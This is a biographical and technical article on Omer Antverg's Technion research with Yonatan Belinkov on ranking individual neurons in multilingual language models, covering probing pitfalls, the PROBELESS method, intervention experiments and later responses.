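# Omer Antverg: Technion research on individual neurons in language models

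## Who is Omer Antverg, and what does the public record show?

Omer Antverg is a computer scientist who earned a master's degree at the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology, in 2022, with a thesis on individual neurons in language models. A language model turns every word it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and in this research a "neuron" is one number in that list. Antverg studied which neurons matter for a given grammatical property, such as verb tense, and whether the usual methods of finding them are reliable. Yonatan Belinkov, the thesis adviser, co-authored all of this work.

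Omer Antverg's short public record consists of three papers, a seminar and a thesis, all from 2021 and 2022. Antverg was later listed as a contributor to two large language model projects.

### The Technion work, 2021–2022

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) posted a preprint, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, in October 2021. Researchers at the time mostly looked for important neurons with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's representation. They ranked the neurons with the probe and then graded the ranking with the same probe. Antverg and Belinkov objected that this confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking, and that it picks up information in the representation whether or not the model uses it. They compared two existing ranking methods with a simpler one of their own, which needs no probe. The paper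 was part of the 2022 programme of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. Its acknowledgements thank Lucas Torroba Hennigen, the lead author of one of the two criticised methods, for comments.

A related paper, *Are All Neurons Created Equal?* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), went to the XAI4Debugging workshop at NeurIPS 2021, another large conference in the field. The workshop was about using explanations of AI systems to find and diagnose their faults. The paper covers much the same ground as the ICLR version, but in its abstract Antverg and Belinkov name only one fault in the standard method, the confusion between probe and ranking. They put more emphasis on practical use: a person can control a model's output "to some extent" through individual neurons, and so debug it. In the ICLR version, they treat the gap between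 what a representation contains and what the model uses as a second fault, equal to the first.

Antverg presented the research to the computer science faculty in an online master's seminar on 9 March 2022. The abstract of Antverg (2022), *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, mostly repeats the ICLR paper's abstract, but begins with a few sentences for people who do not work on language models. The faculty's Hebrew notice for the talk, *ניתוח נוירונים בודדים במודלי שפה* (2022), gives the name as עומר אנטורג.

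The third paper, *IDANI* (Antverg, Ben-David and Belinkov, June 2022), applied the neuron rankings to domain adaptation instead of grammar. Domain adaptation is the problem of making a model trained on one kind of text work on another. IDANI stands for "Inference-time Domain Adaptation via Neuron-level Interventions", and the method shifts a few neurons towards the values they usually have on familiar text, without retraining the model. The paper appeared at a workshop on language processing with little data. It is the only paper on the *Omer Antverg* page of the ACL Anthology, the standard archive of computational linguistics papers, because the Anthology does not index ICLR.

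Technion's catalogue *PhD and MSc Theses* lists the thesis as "Investigating the Importance of Individual Neurons in Language Models", a slightly different title from the seminar's. It gives the year of graduation as 2022, without a month.

### Belinkov, Ben-David and the group

According to his Technion page, Belinkov studied mathematics and Arabic at Tel Aviv University, then wrote a master's thesis there on the Arabic dialect of Jisir izZarga while working as a software engineer. For his doctorate at MIT, under James Glass, he analysed the internal representations of deep learning models for translation and speech recognition. He finished it in 2018, went to Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow, and is now an associate professor at the Technion. The Israel Young Academy lists his interests as interpreting the internal mechanisms of AI models, assessing their robustness and safety, and making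 them easier to control. As of 2026 he was on sabbatical at Harvard's Kempner Institute. In Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), he describes work on detecting when a model is about to produce nonsense, and on deleting knowledge from models, such as private details about a person or instructions for building a bomb.

Antverg's first paper, the ICLR paper, was in good part a criticism of methods that his adviser, Belinkov, had helped to build. One of the two ranking methods it examines, known there as LINEAR, comes from a 2019 paper by Fahim Dalvi and others, including Belinkov and Glass. Belinkov also co-wrote a 2020 follow-up, which the ICLR paper cites as an example of the faulty procedure. If anything, this counts in the ICLR paper's favour, because Belinkov knew the procedure first-hand and had no obvious motive to exaggerate its faults.

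Eyal Ben-David, also at the Technion, joined only for IDANI and brought expertise in domain adaptation, the other half of that paper's subject. IDANI cites his earlier work in the area, some of it with Roi Reichart, including a method for adapting a model to domains absent from its training data.

The thesis catalogue lists eight theses under Belinkov, all for master's degrees. Judging by the titles, Antverg's was one of a minority about how models work internally. Shachar Katz (2024) visualised the flow of semantic information through transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, and Alon Mor (2023) sped up a method for combining explanations of single predictions into an explanation of the whole model. Most of the others dealt with models that learn biases from their data. Dimion Asael (2021), Yana Dranker (2022) and Reda Igbaria (2023) worked on dataset biases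 or on training methods meant to resist them, and Shadi Iskander (2024) worked on social bias. Michael Mendelson (2021) combined the two subjects by studying how removing a bias affects a model's internal representations.

Both the ICLR paper and IDANI acknowledge a grant from the Israel Science Foundation and an Azrieli Foundation fellowship for early-career faculty. Belinkov also held a Viterbi Fellowship at the Technion. The ICLR experiments ran on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card people buy for gaming.

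### Later traces

In November 2022 Antverg was credited on a much bigger project, BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). BigScience, an open collaboration that began with the company Hugging Face and French researchers working on language, built it on a French public supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered to take part, and hundreds contributed directly to what the project released, according to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022). The paper lists Antverg under "Evaluation and Interpretability", with about seventy others, including Belinkov. There is no public record of what Antverg did on the project.

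Antverg next appears in *Jamba-1.5* (August 2024), a technical report on a pair of language models from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The contributor list places Antverg under "Pre- and Post-Training". In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns from web pages, books and code. In post-training, developers teach it to hold conversations and follow instructions, in this case largely with examples generated by other models. The Jamba design uses one transformer layer for every seven layers of another type, called Mamba, mainly to save memory on long documents. The larger model has 398 billion parameters and uses 94 billion of them at a time. On a text of 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it needs 9 gigabytes for its running record of the text, compared with 80 for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 70B. Antverg is also among some sixty authors listed on the ICLR 2025 conference version, Lenz,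 Lieber and colleagues (2025), *Jamba*.

None of these lists prints an affiliation beside the name, but a namesake is unlikely because the full name matches each time, Belinkov is on every list, and the BLOOM list places the name under the heading for Antverg's own field. The nature of the job is less clear. The Jamba-1.5 list has no job titles or dates, and being on it does not prove a staff position, since Belinkov, a Technion professor, is on it too. The author list of the first Jamba paper, from March 2024, includes Belinkov but not Antverg. This could equally mean that Antverg joined the work between the two papers or that the first paper had a stricter rule about whom to credit.

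Antverg has no known talks, interviews or posts on AI safety or AI governance. The closest is the short ethics statement in Antverg and Belinkov's ICLR paper. They suggest that their method could reduce gender bias by identifying the neurons responsible for gender, and concede that malicious actors could use it to increase discrimination. *Jamba-1.5* has a section on alignment, with sixty rules of conduct that AI21 Labs matched to the OECD's AI principles, but nothing connects Antverg to that section.

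### Representations, neurons and probes

Most of Antverg's experiments used M-BERT, a multilingual version of Google's BERT that processes a sentence in twelve successive layers. In the sentence "She was late", each layer computes a new list of 768 numbers for "was", and that list is the word's representation at that layer. The numbers depend on the rest of the sentence as well as on the word. Antverg and Belinkov used representations from layers 2, 7 and 12 to cover the beginning, middle and end of the model. When M-BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' representations so that every word had one list per layer.

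A neuron is one position in the list, so neuron 5 of "was" at layer 7 is the fifth of those 768 numbers. Other researchers often use the word for a unit inside a layer, so results about "neurons" from different papers aren't always about the same thing. Training determines the values and nobody assigns the positions a meaning, so a person who looks at the raw list learns nothing from it about English verbs.

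An attribute is a property that researchers look for in the model, such as tense or number. For the word "was", the value of tense is past and the value of number is singular. Antverg and Belinkov took the correct values from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences in many languages. They studied thirteen attributes in nine languages, from Arabic to Turkish. For each attribute, they left out words that lack it, such as "pizza" in English, which has no grammatical gender.

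To find out whether the 768 numbers contain the tense of "was", a researcher trains a probe. The first step is to run many sentences through the language model and save the representation of each verb together with its correct tense. The language model itself stays as it is, and only the probe learns. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives every neuron a weight and adds up the results. With just two possible answers, past and present, it comes down to one sum:

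score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

Here h₁ is the value of the first neuron for the current word, w₁ is the weight the probe gives that neuron, and b is a constant. A positive score means "past" and a negative one means "present". Training adjusts the weights so that the probe's answers match the annotations as often as possible, and the researcher then tests the probe on sentences outside the training data. If it classifies "was" and most other verbs correctly, the representation encodes tense, in the limited sense that a classifier can predict tense from it.

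By 2021 there were many such studies of whole representations, but far fewer of single neurons. A probe that works on all 768 numbers doesn't show whether information about tense is concentrated in a few of them or spread across them all. Antverg and Belinkov give several reasons to find out. One is control over what a model writes. If thirty neurons carry most of the information about tense, changing them might turn "sleeps" into "slept" without altering the rest of the word's meaning. Belinkov and other researchers had already tried to steer machine translations this way in 2019. Another reason is that engineers who know which parts of a model do little can remove them to make it smaller and faster. The last is scientific curiosity about how a network that learned only from text comes to store something like grammar.

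All of these uses need a neuron ranking, an ordering of the 768 neurons from most to least important for the attribute. A linear probe seems to provide one with no extra step, since the neurons can be sorted by the size of their weights. A large weight on neuron 212 would mean that this neuron contributed a lot to telling "was" from "is". Researchers commonly checked such a ranking by keeping only its top neurons, say the first fifty, and measuring how well the same probe could still predict the tense from them.

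## Why can a good probe make a bad neuron ranking look good?

This check measures the probe's accuracy on the top neurons, which depends on both which neurons the ranking put first and how well the probe predicts tense from whatever neurons it gets. A strong probe can score higher on badly chosen neurons than a weak probe does on the best fifty in the model. This is the first fault that Antverg and Belinkov describe in their ICLR paper. If one group reports 90% with its own probe and ranking, and another reports 85% with a different probe and ranking, nobody can tell from those figures whose ranking is better.

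The check can also be partly circular. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues ranked BERT's neurons by the weights of a linear probe. They then set all but the top fifth to zero and tested the same trained probe on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on). It got 90% of words right, compared with 28% when they kept a random fifth and 17% when they kept the lowest-ranked fifth, and they concluded that the ranking was correct. But a linear probe computes a weighted sum, so removing the neurons with the smallest weights was always likely to change that sum least. They also retrained the probe on the selected neurons alone, which removes the circularity but still doesn't separate the quality of the probe from the quality of the ranking.

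### Three ways to rank 768 neurons

Nobody can find the best ranking by trying them all, because 768 neurons can be ordered in 768! ways (768 × 767 × … × 1), a number with nearly 1,900 digits. Even finding the best set of fifty is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Scoring the neurons one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because a neuron's usefulness depends on which others are chosen with it. If two neurons each predict tense well but duplicate each other, the best pair may combine one of them with a third neuron that is weaker on its own.

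Greedy search, a common shortcut, picks the best single neuron, then the neuron that works best with it, and so on. With an ordinary probe, every candidate set needs a new round of training. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) estimate that choosing fifty neurons this way would require training more than 37,000 probes. A full greedy ranking of 768 neurons with a linear probe would take 768 + 767 + … + 1, or 295,296, rounds of training, not the 768! that Antverg and Belinkov state. Even the smaller number is impractical for 156 experiments.

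**LINEAR** avoids the search. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, published at a conference in 2019, trained one linear probe on all the neurons and sorted them by the absolute size of their weights. Training minimises the probe's errors plus two penalties:

loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw²

The first penalty pushes small weights to zero, so the probe uses fewer neurons. The second spreads the weight over neurons that carry the same information, whereas the first alone might keep one and drop the rest. The researcher's choice of λ₁ and λ₂ affects the ranking.

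With more than two labels, each neuron has a weight for every label, and the method has to combine these weights into one ranking. Antverg and Belinkov noticed that Dalvi and colleagues' procedure gave each label an equal share of the places in the ranking. If ten neurons matter for one label and only two for another, each label still gets five of the first ten places, which puts three useless neurons ahead of five useful ones. Antverg and Belinkov instead averaged each neuron's absolute weights, which worked better in early tests. The LINEAR method in their experiments is therefore a slightly improved version of the one they criticise.

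Probe weights are still an unreliable measure of a neuron's importance. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) suspected that the weights depend too much on the penalties used in training, on correlations between neurons and on how widely each neuron varies. For example, a neuron with values between −0.1 and 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one with values between −1 and 1 to change the probe's score by the same amount.

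**GAUSSIAN**, their own method, ranks neurons by how well a probe performs on them. The probe fits a bell curve in 768 dimensions to the representations of past-tense verbs, and another to those of present-tense verbs. Each curve consists of a mean for every neuron and a table of how the neurons vary together. For a new word, the probe works out how likely its representation is under each curve, multiplies by how common each tense is, and picks the larger result:

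P(tense | h) ∝ P(h | tense) × P(tense)

Keeping only the entries for neurons 5 and 212 gives the curve for those two alone. A single round of training therefore gives a probe for every possible set of neurons, which makes greedy search practical. On M-BERT, two neurons were enough to largely separate English past from present, and about 35 captured a reasonable amount of the information about an attribute on average. The method's weak point is its assumption that representations follow a bell curve. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conceded, after a reviewer raised the issue, that real ones are unlikely to do so.

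**PROBELESS**, Antverg and Belinkov's method, trains nothing. It averages the representations of all words with a given label, which gives one mean vector q(z) for each label z, and adds up the absolute differences between the means:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, over all pairs of labels z, z′

The result r has one score per neuron, and the highest score comes first. Here is the calculation for three neurons and three tenses, with invented numbers:

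| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean for past | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Mean for present | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mean for future | 0.5 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| Past and present differ by | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Past and future differ by | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Present and future differ by | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Score | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The ranking is 2, 3, 1. In a language with only past and present, it would be 3, 1, 2, and neuron 2 would drop from first to last. (Read literally, the formula counts each pair twice, which doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged.)

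The formula ignores how much a neuron varies among words with the same label. If neuron 3 swings between −20 and 20 from one past-tense verb to the next, a difference of 1.2 between the means is of little use, but the neuron gets the same score as if its values barely varied. The formula also ignores how neurons work in combination, so a duplicate of a high-ranking neuron will rank high too, although it adds nothing. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) make this second objection to all methods that work from averages and counts.

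### Two probes crossed with seven rankings

To separate the probe's effect from the ranking's, Antverg and Belinkov tested both the LINEAR and GAUSSIAN probes with seven rankings: those from the three methods, the reverse of each, and a random order. They tested each of the fourteen combinations on the top neurons of its ranking, up to 150. Not every language marks every attribute, so the thirteen attributes, nine languages (Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish) and three layers gave 156 configurations. They repeated the experiments on XLM-R, a similar multilingual model from Facebook, and got very similar results.

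Almost half the configurations gave the results one would hope for. For example, for definiteness (the difference between "a house" and "the house") in Bulgarian at layer 7, every ranking in its proper order beat the random ranking, and the random ranking beat every reversed one, with every probe.

The rest followed two odder patterns. For part of speech in Hindi at layer 12, the GAUSSIAN probe was so strong that, beyond a certain number of neurons, it did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the LINEAR probe did with its own ranking. For animacy in Russian at layer 2, the GAUSSIAN probe's accuracy began to fall as it received more neurons and ended up below that of always guessing the most common label, so the LINEAR probe did better even with a random or reversed ranking. In these cases, someone comparing methods in the usual way, by each probe's accuracy on its top neurons,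 could have preferred a ranking that puts the worst neurons first.

This result strongly undermines comparisons between methods. It also undermines claims about how many neurons an attribute needs, since a better probe needs fewer. But with the probe held fixed, the proper order beat the random one and the random one beat the reversed one in most configurations, and significance tests confirmed this for both probes. All three methods generally place informative neurons above uninformative ones, so Durrani and colleagues' basic claim that their ranking was better than chance still holds.

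### Why the GAUSSIAN probe scored higher

When both probes used the same ranking, GAUSSIAN was usually more accurate. It was significantly better with six of the seven rankings at ten neurons, and with five at 50 and at 150. Antverg and Belinkov attribute much of this advantage to memorisation. A probe can correctly label "was" as past tense because the representation encodes tense, or because the probe has memorised the label for that word.

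A control task helps to show whether a probe is using grammatical information in the neurons or just memorising a label for each word. Researchers give every word a random label and keep it fixed, so that "was" might always be label 2 and "runs" always label 1. Because the labels are random, the probe can get them right only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on tense and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 35 points. Another that scores 96% and 85% has a selectivity of only 11 points, so its 96% is much weaker evidence that the neurons encode tense.

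John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the selectivity measure in 2019. Tiago Pimentel and others soon challenged the distinction behind it, between a representation rich in knowledge and a probe that learns the task by itself. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended the distinction and found that selectivity and the rival measure from Pimentel's group mostly gave the same results about which probes were good.

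In every configuration, beyond a certain number of neurons, LINEAR was more selective than GAUSSIAN with any ranking. The part-of-speech results are also consistent with memorisation. Most of those configurations followed the same pattern as Hindi, and many words in the data are pronouns, determiners and other members of short, closed lists, which are easy to memorise. But memorisation may not be the whole explanation. A linear probe can only draw a straight boundary between past and present, while GAUSSIAN's boundary can curve, and Stańczak and colleagues believe this is why GAUSSIAN does well on small sets of neurons.

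The failure on Russian animacy has a different cause. Few or none of the neurons that carry information about animacy follow a bell curve, so GAUSSIAN models them badly.

Stańczak and colleagues, who include GAUSSIAN's three creators, later measured how severe this can be. They gave several probes the same random sets of neurons, so that no ranking could affect the results, and estimated how much information about the attribute each probe recovered, on a scale where 1 is everything and 0 is nothing. With all 768 neurons, LINEAR averaged 0.78 and GAUSSIAN about −1,067. True information can't be negative, but GAUSSIAN's estimate was, because the probe was very confident when it was wrong. GAUSSIAN still tended to do better on plain accuracy, which ignores confidence.

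A probe's weaknesses can also affect its ranking. In all three example configurations, the LINEAR probe did better with GAUSSIAN's ranking than with its own when the set of neurons was small, although one would expect each probe to do best with its own ranking. As the set grew, LINEAR's own ranking overtook GAUSSIAN's. Antverg and Belinkov suggest two reasons for this change. GAUSSIAN uses a greedy search, which considers every option for the first neuron but then only sets that extend its earlier choices, so it misses more good sets as it goes on. Also, an informative neuron whose values don't follow a bell curve is unlikely to improve the GAUSSIAN probe, so the method leaves it out.

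PROBELESS gave decent results but usually did worse than the other two rankings, perhaps partly because it tends to rank duplicate neurons high. It did best in the paper's other test, which changes neurons inside the model.

### Overlap between languages and methods

Antverg and Belinkov also compared the rankings directly, without any probe, by counting how many of the top 100 neurons two rankings share. With PROBELESS at layer 7 of M-BERT, the rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70. Two random selections of 100 from the layer's 768 neurons would share about 13 (100 × 100 / 768). This suggests that M-BERT stores singular and plural in many of the same neurons for both languages.

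LINEAR showed less overlap between languages than PROBELESS, and GAUSSIAN showed almost none, which Antverg and Belinkov consider a possible weakness of GAUSSIAN. The overlap doesn't depend on using PROBELESS, since Stańczak and colleagues, with a new probe and greedy search, also found significant overlap among the top 30 neurons for grammatical number in Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic.

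In XLM-R, PROBELESS rankings for every pair of configurations overlapped at least as much as expected by chance, even for unrelated attributes. Antverg and Belinkov infer that some XLM-R neurons encode several attributes at once. Alternatively, a few neurons may have very large values and so get high scores for every attribute.

The three methods also agreed to some extent. Three random lists of 100 neurons would share between one and two neurons on average, and the three methods' lists shared more than that in every configuration. LINEAR and PROBELESS usually had the most neurons in common.

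### How the earlier methods' authors responded

Those who responded mostly agreed. In their survey, Sajjad and two colleagues, who all co-wrote LINEAR, credit Antverg and Belinkov with the advice to evaluate a ranking by a method that differs in principle from the one that produced it.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) tested the criticism in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. They trained a plain linear probe to recognise parts of speech from the top BERT neurons in several rankings. With thirty neurons, two rankings from linear probes reached 95% and 93%, PROBELESS 92%, and a random selection 81%. With a hundred, the random selection reached 92%, six points behind the best. Fan and colleagues conclude that the test favours rankings made by similar probes, and that a probe can learn the task from almost any neurons. Both conclusions are plausible, but the figures don't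 prove them. The rankings from linear probes may simply be a little better, and random neurons may do well because BERT spreads this information widely.

They proposed replacing accuracy with a vote, in which a ranking is good if its top neurons are also near the top in other methods' rankings. On BERT, PROBELESS came first with 0.53, ahead of LINEAR with 0.51, while GAUSSIAN scored 0.17 and a random order scored 0.02. PROBELESS also came first on average in the other two models they tried.

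As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, similar methods can dominate such a vote, and three of their six were linear probes that differed only in their penalties. PROBELESS isn't one of those three, which makes its first place more convincing. GAUSSIAN's low score is harder to interpret because its greedy search gains little from adding a neuron that duplicates one already chosen. Its ranking will therefore differ from those that place both neurons high, even if its own set is more informative. All six methods could also favor the same neurons because they encode an attribute, even if the model doesn't rely on any of them.

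## Does a model use the information that a probe finds in it?

A probe that reads verb tense from a layer shows only that the layer encodes tense. The representation of "was" has to identify the word, and the word determines the tense, so a probe could succeed even if no later layer used tense. The second fault that Antverg and Belinkov describe is that researchers ranked neurons by encoded information without checking whether the model used it. Yanai Elazar, Amir Feder and others had already shown that models don't necessarily use what a probe finds in a whole representation, but studies of individual neurons had mostly ignored the problem.

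### Changing neurons while the model runs

Antverg and Belinkov tested this by altering M-BERT's representations partway through a run and checking whether its predictions changed. At layer 7, for example, they let the first seven layers process a sentence as usual, altered the top-ranked neurons in the representation of every word that has the attribute, and ran the remaining five layers. They then read the word that the model predicted at each position. They hid none of the words, so an unaltered run should return the original sentence. If a prediction changes, the later layers must have used the altered values. The test involves no probe, so a strong probe can't make up for a bad ranking.

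The first measure is the error rate, the share of predictions that differ from the original word. A high error rate shows that the later layers depend on the altered neurons, but not what those layers use the neurons for, because changing "makes" to "and" would count as much as changing it to "made".

The second measure, "correct lemma, wrong value" (CLWV), is therefore stricter. It is the share of all predictions that keep the word's lemma (its dictionary form) but change its value for the attribute. In a test of tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts. Changing it to "make" doesn't, because the tense is still present, and changing it to "prepared" doesn't, because that is a different verb.

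The predicted words are new, so they have no human annotations. Antverg and Belinkov used spaCy, an open-source language toolkit, to find the words' lemmas and attribute values. The toolkit could handle only three of their nine languages, so they tested tense and number in English, Spanish and French, and gender in Spanish and French. With three layers for each combination of language and attribute, that makes 24 configurations, compared with 156 in the probing experiments.

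### Ablation and translation

Researchers usually intervened by ablation, which sets the chosen neurons to zero to try to erase what they encode. This had very little effect, and in most configurations Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or "if", and after 600 to 700 neurons were zeroed it produced meaningless punctuation. In some configurations, zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing them from the top.

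Their alternative, translation, has nothing to do with translating between languages. It moves a representation in the geometric sense, from the average for one label towards the average for another:

h′ₙ = hₙ + αₙ (q(z′)ₙ − q(z)ₙ)

Here hₙ is the current value of neuron n, q(z)ₙ is its average over words with the present label, and q(z′)ₙ is its average over words with the desired one. The coefficient αₙ equals a scaling value β for the top-ranked neuron and falls on a logarithmic scale to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Neurons outside the chosen set stay as they are. Hila Gonen and others had used a similar shift in 2020 to change the language of a word, but with one coefficient for all neurons.

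Antverg and Belinkov tried scaling values from 1 to 12. Low values changed few words in the intended way, and high ones changed more but caused even more unrelated errors, so they settled on 8, which is very large. For example, if the top-ranked neuron averages 0.1 for present-tense verbs and 0.9 for past-tense verbs, a scaling value of 1 would move it from 0.1 to 0.9 for a typical present-tense verb, but a value of 8 moves it to 6.5 (0.1 + 8 × 0.8). The test therefore shows how the later layers respond to neuron values that may never occur in ordinary text, which is weaker evidence about how they respond to normal values.

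Translating neurons could still change a word's gender or tense. For Spanish gender at layer 2, translating the top 50 PROBELESS neurons gave an error rate of 49% and a CLWV of 37%, so about three-quarters of the errors were the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing the same neurons gave an error rate of 1% and a CLWV of 0%. The workshop version's examples for English tense include "using" becoming "used" and "think" becoming "thought".

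Ablation may have failed for two reasons. Other neurons may carry the same information, so the later layers still receive it. Zero may also be an ordinary value for many neurons. If a neuron averages −0.5 for one label and 0.7 for the other, setting it to zero puts it near the midpoint between the two averages, and the decision then depends on the other neurons.

This matters for other research because researchers can easily mistake a weak effect from ablation for proof that a model ignores a neuron. *Much Easier Said than Done*, a study of linear probes, found that ablating the units that these probes ranked as most important only slightly hurt a network's performance, and only in some cases. That result fits the second fault well. But M-BERT made almost no errors when its 50 Spanish gender neurons were set to zero, even though it clearly responded when their values were shifted instead.

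### Which ranking did best

In every configuration, translating the top neurons of a ranking did more than translating random ones, and translating the bottom neurons did nothing. CLWV rose as the set of neurons grew and then levelled off. Antverg and Belinkov compared the three rankings at this saturation point, after which two consecutive steps each raised CLWV by less than 5%. They did this for M-BERT, for XLM-R and for three models that each handle a single language. Counting which ranking had the highest CLWV in each of their 24 configurations gives this:

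| | PROBELESS | LINEAR | GAUSSIAN | Tie for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Single-language models | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

On M-BERT, PROBELESS also levelled off with the fewest neurons, or tied for the fewest, in 20 of the 24 cases. For Spanish number at layer 12, for example, PROBELESS reached 40% with 80 neurons, while LINEAR reached 23% with 150 and GAUSSIAN reached 16% with 140.

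English tense is the clearest exception. On M-BERT, LINEAR scored 39%, 37% and 51% at the three layers, and PROBELESS scored 38%, 34% and 46%, although PROBELESS needed only 30 neurons and LINEAR needed 50 or 60. LINEAR also scored higher at all three layers in XLM-R (34% to 9% at layer 7) and in the English-only model. On French tense, PROBELESS did worse than LINEAR at every layer of the French-only model, and its lead in XLM-R is too small to mean much.

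Some attributes barely changed under any ranking. For English number on M-BERT, the best result at any layer was 17%. The single-language models were easier to control. For French number at layer 2, PROBELESS reached 51% with ten neurons in the French model, compared with 25% with sixty in M-BERT. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that these models are simpler and have smaller vocabularies.

PROBELESS also caused the most errors overall, many of them unrelated to the attribute. Antverg and Belinkov infer that PROBELESS tends to select neurons the model also uses for other attributes. Using those neurons to change a word's gender would also do some damage to its meaning.

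The main evidence for the second fault is that GAUSSIAN's ranking was the best for small sets of neurons in the probing tests but usually the worst on M-BERT in the tests described here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but isn't the same.

Another possible explanation is that the two tests favor different sets of neurons. GAUSSIAN's greedy search tends to leave out neurons that duplicate information already in the set, which helps when a probe has to predict tense from ten neurons. But in an intervention, the omitted duplicates keep their old values, and later layers can still get the old tense from them. PROBELESS ranks duplicates high, so an intervention that follows its ranking changes them together. The model could therefore be using all of GAUSSIAN's neurons even if intervening on them works badly.

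### Does the test favour PROBELESS?

A more serious problem, which Antverg and Belinkov don't discuss, is that translation and PROBELESS rely on the same quantity. For an attribute with two labels, such as Spanish gender, PROBELESS sorts neurons by the gap between each neuron's averages for the two labels. Translation moves each neuron by a multiple of that gap, and the multiple is largest at the top of the ranking. For a given number of neurons, no other ranking can move the representation further in total.

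Suppose three neurons have gaps of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, and translation changes the two ranked highest, with coefficients of 8 and 4. PROBELESS ranks the neurons in that order, so the total movement is 8 × 1.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 12.8. A ranking that puts the third neuron first and the second neuron second gives a total of 8 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4. If the first ranking changes more words, the model may use the neurons in that ranking more, or the test may just have moved them about three times as far.

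The objection explains PROBELESS's high error rate very well. It would also explain why LINEAR usually came second, since LINEAR's top neurons overlap with PROBELESS's more than GAUSSIAN's do.

Ablation could in principle show whether PROBELESS led because its neurons were pushed further, since setting neurons to zero involves no averages. Antverg and Belinkov found "no distinct differences between the rankings" under ablation, as one would expect if that were the reason. But ablation had so little effect under any ranking that it could hardly have revealed a real difference.

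The results for English tense are better evidence, and they count against the objection. Tense has only two labels, past and present, which gives PROBELESS its full advantage, yet it lost to LINEAR in all nine comparisons. In XLM-R at layer 7, PROBELESS moved 60 neurons and LINEAR moved 50. PROBELESS necessarily moved its neurons further in total, but it changed the tense of far fewer verbs. So the choice of neurons matters as well as the distance. Moving the neurons too far might also have destroyed the words instead of changing their tense.

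A fairer test would move the neurons by the same total amount for every ranking, or replace the chosen neurons' values with those from a real word that has the other label. Until someone runs such a test, it remains unproven that PROBELESS is better at finding the neurons a model uses. There is stronger support for the practical result that, on M-BERT, translation usually changes more word forms with fewer neurons when it uses the PROBELESS ranking than when it uses either of the others.

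### Gender bias and misuse

In the ICLR paper's ethics statement, Antverg and Belinkov hope this kind of control could reduce gender bias. They also warn of misuse, but add that exposing such capabilities may help others develop defences. In the workshop version, they describe a debugging tool with which a developer would examine how gender is spread over the neurons and how often an intervention changes it, to learn how hard a bias would be to reduce.

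Their experiments only slightly support this hope. They measured grammatical gender in Spanish and French, where the word for "table" is feminine, and never tested whether a model associates nurses with women or engineers with men. Even for grammatical gender, PROBELESS changed only 17% to 37% of words as intended on M-BERT, so the risk of misuse is also small, at least with the method as published.

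### Later work on ranking neurons

Fan and colleagues held a vote among methods that ranked PROBELESS first, and they found that it was also the steadiest across layers. On BERT, its agreement score was 0.55 at layer 6 and 0.52 at layer 12, while LINEAR's dropped from 0.54 to 0.39. They measured agreement between rankings and didn't intervene in the model, so their result can't resolve the objection about translation. They also write that PROBELESS can't discover neurons with several functions. It can rank the same neuron high for both gender and number, as it seems to do in XLM-R, but it scores one attribute at a time and can't mark the neuron as shared.

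Some later researchers kept the comparison of averages and refined it. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) looks for neurons that separate original prose from AI-written prose, and ranks them by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the neuron's typical spread:

d = (mean for original text − mean for AI text) / pooled standard deviation

Dividing the gap by the standard deviation corrects a weakness of PROBELESS, which ignores spread. A neuron with a gap of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 10 has a d of 0.12, while one with a gap of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has a d of 2. PROBELESS ranks the first neuron higher, but d ranks the second higher.

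Other researchers turned to gradients, which measure how much the model's output responds to a small change in a neuron. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) argues that methods based on activations, the values neurons take as text passes through the model, can make only two-way distinctions and do worse when there are many possible answers. A gradient gives each neuron a separate value for each possible output word. Part of this criticism applies to PROBELESS because it adds the gaps between all pairs of labels into a single score.

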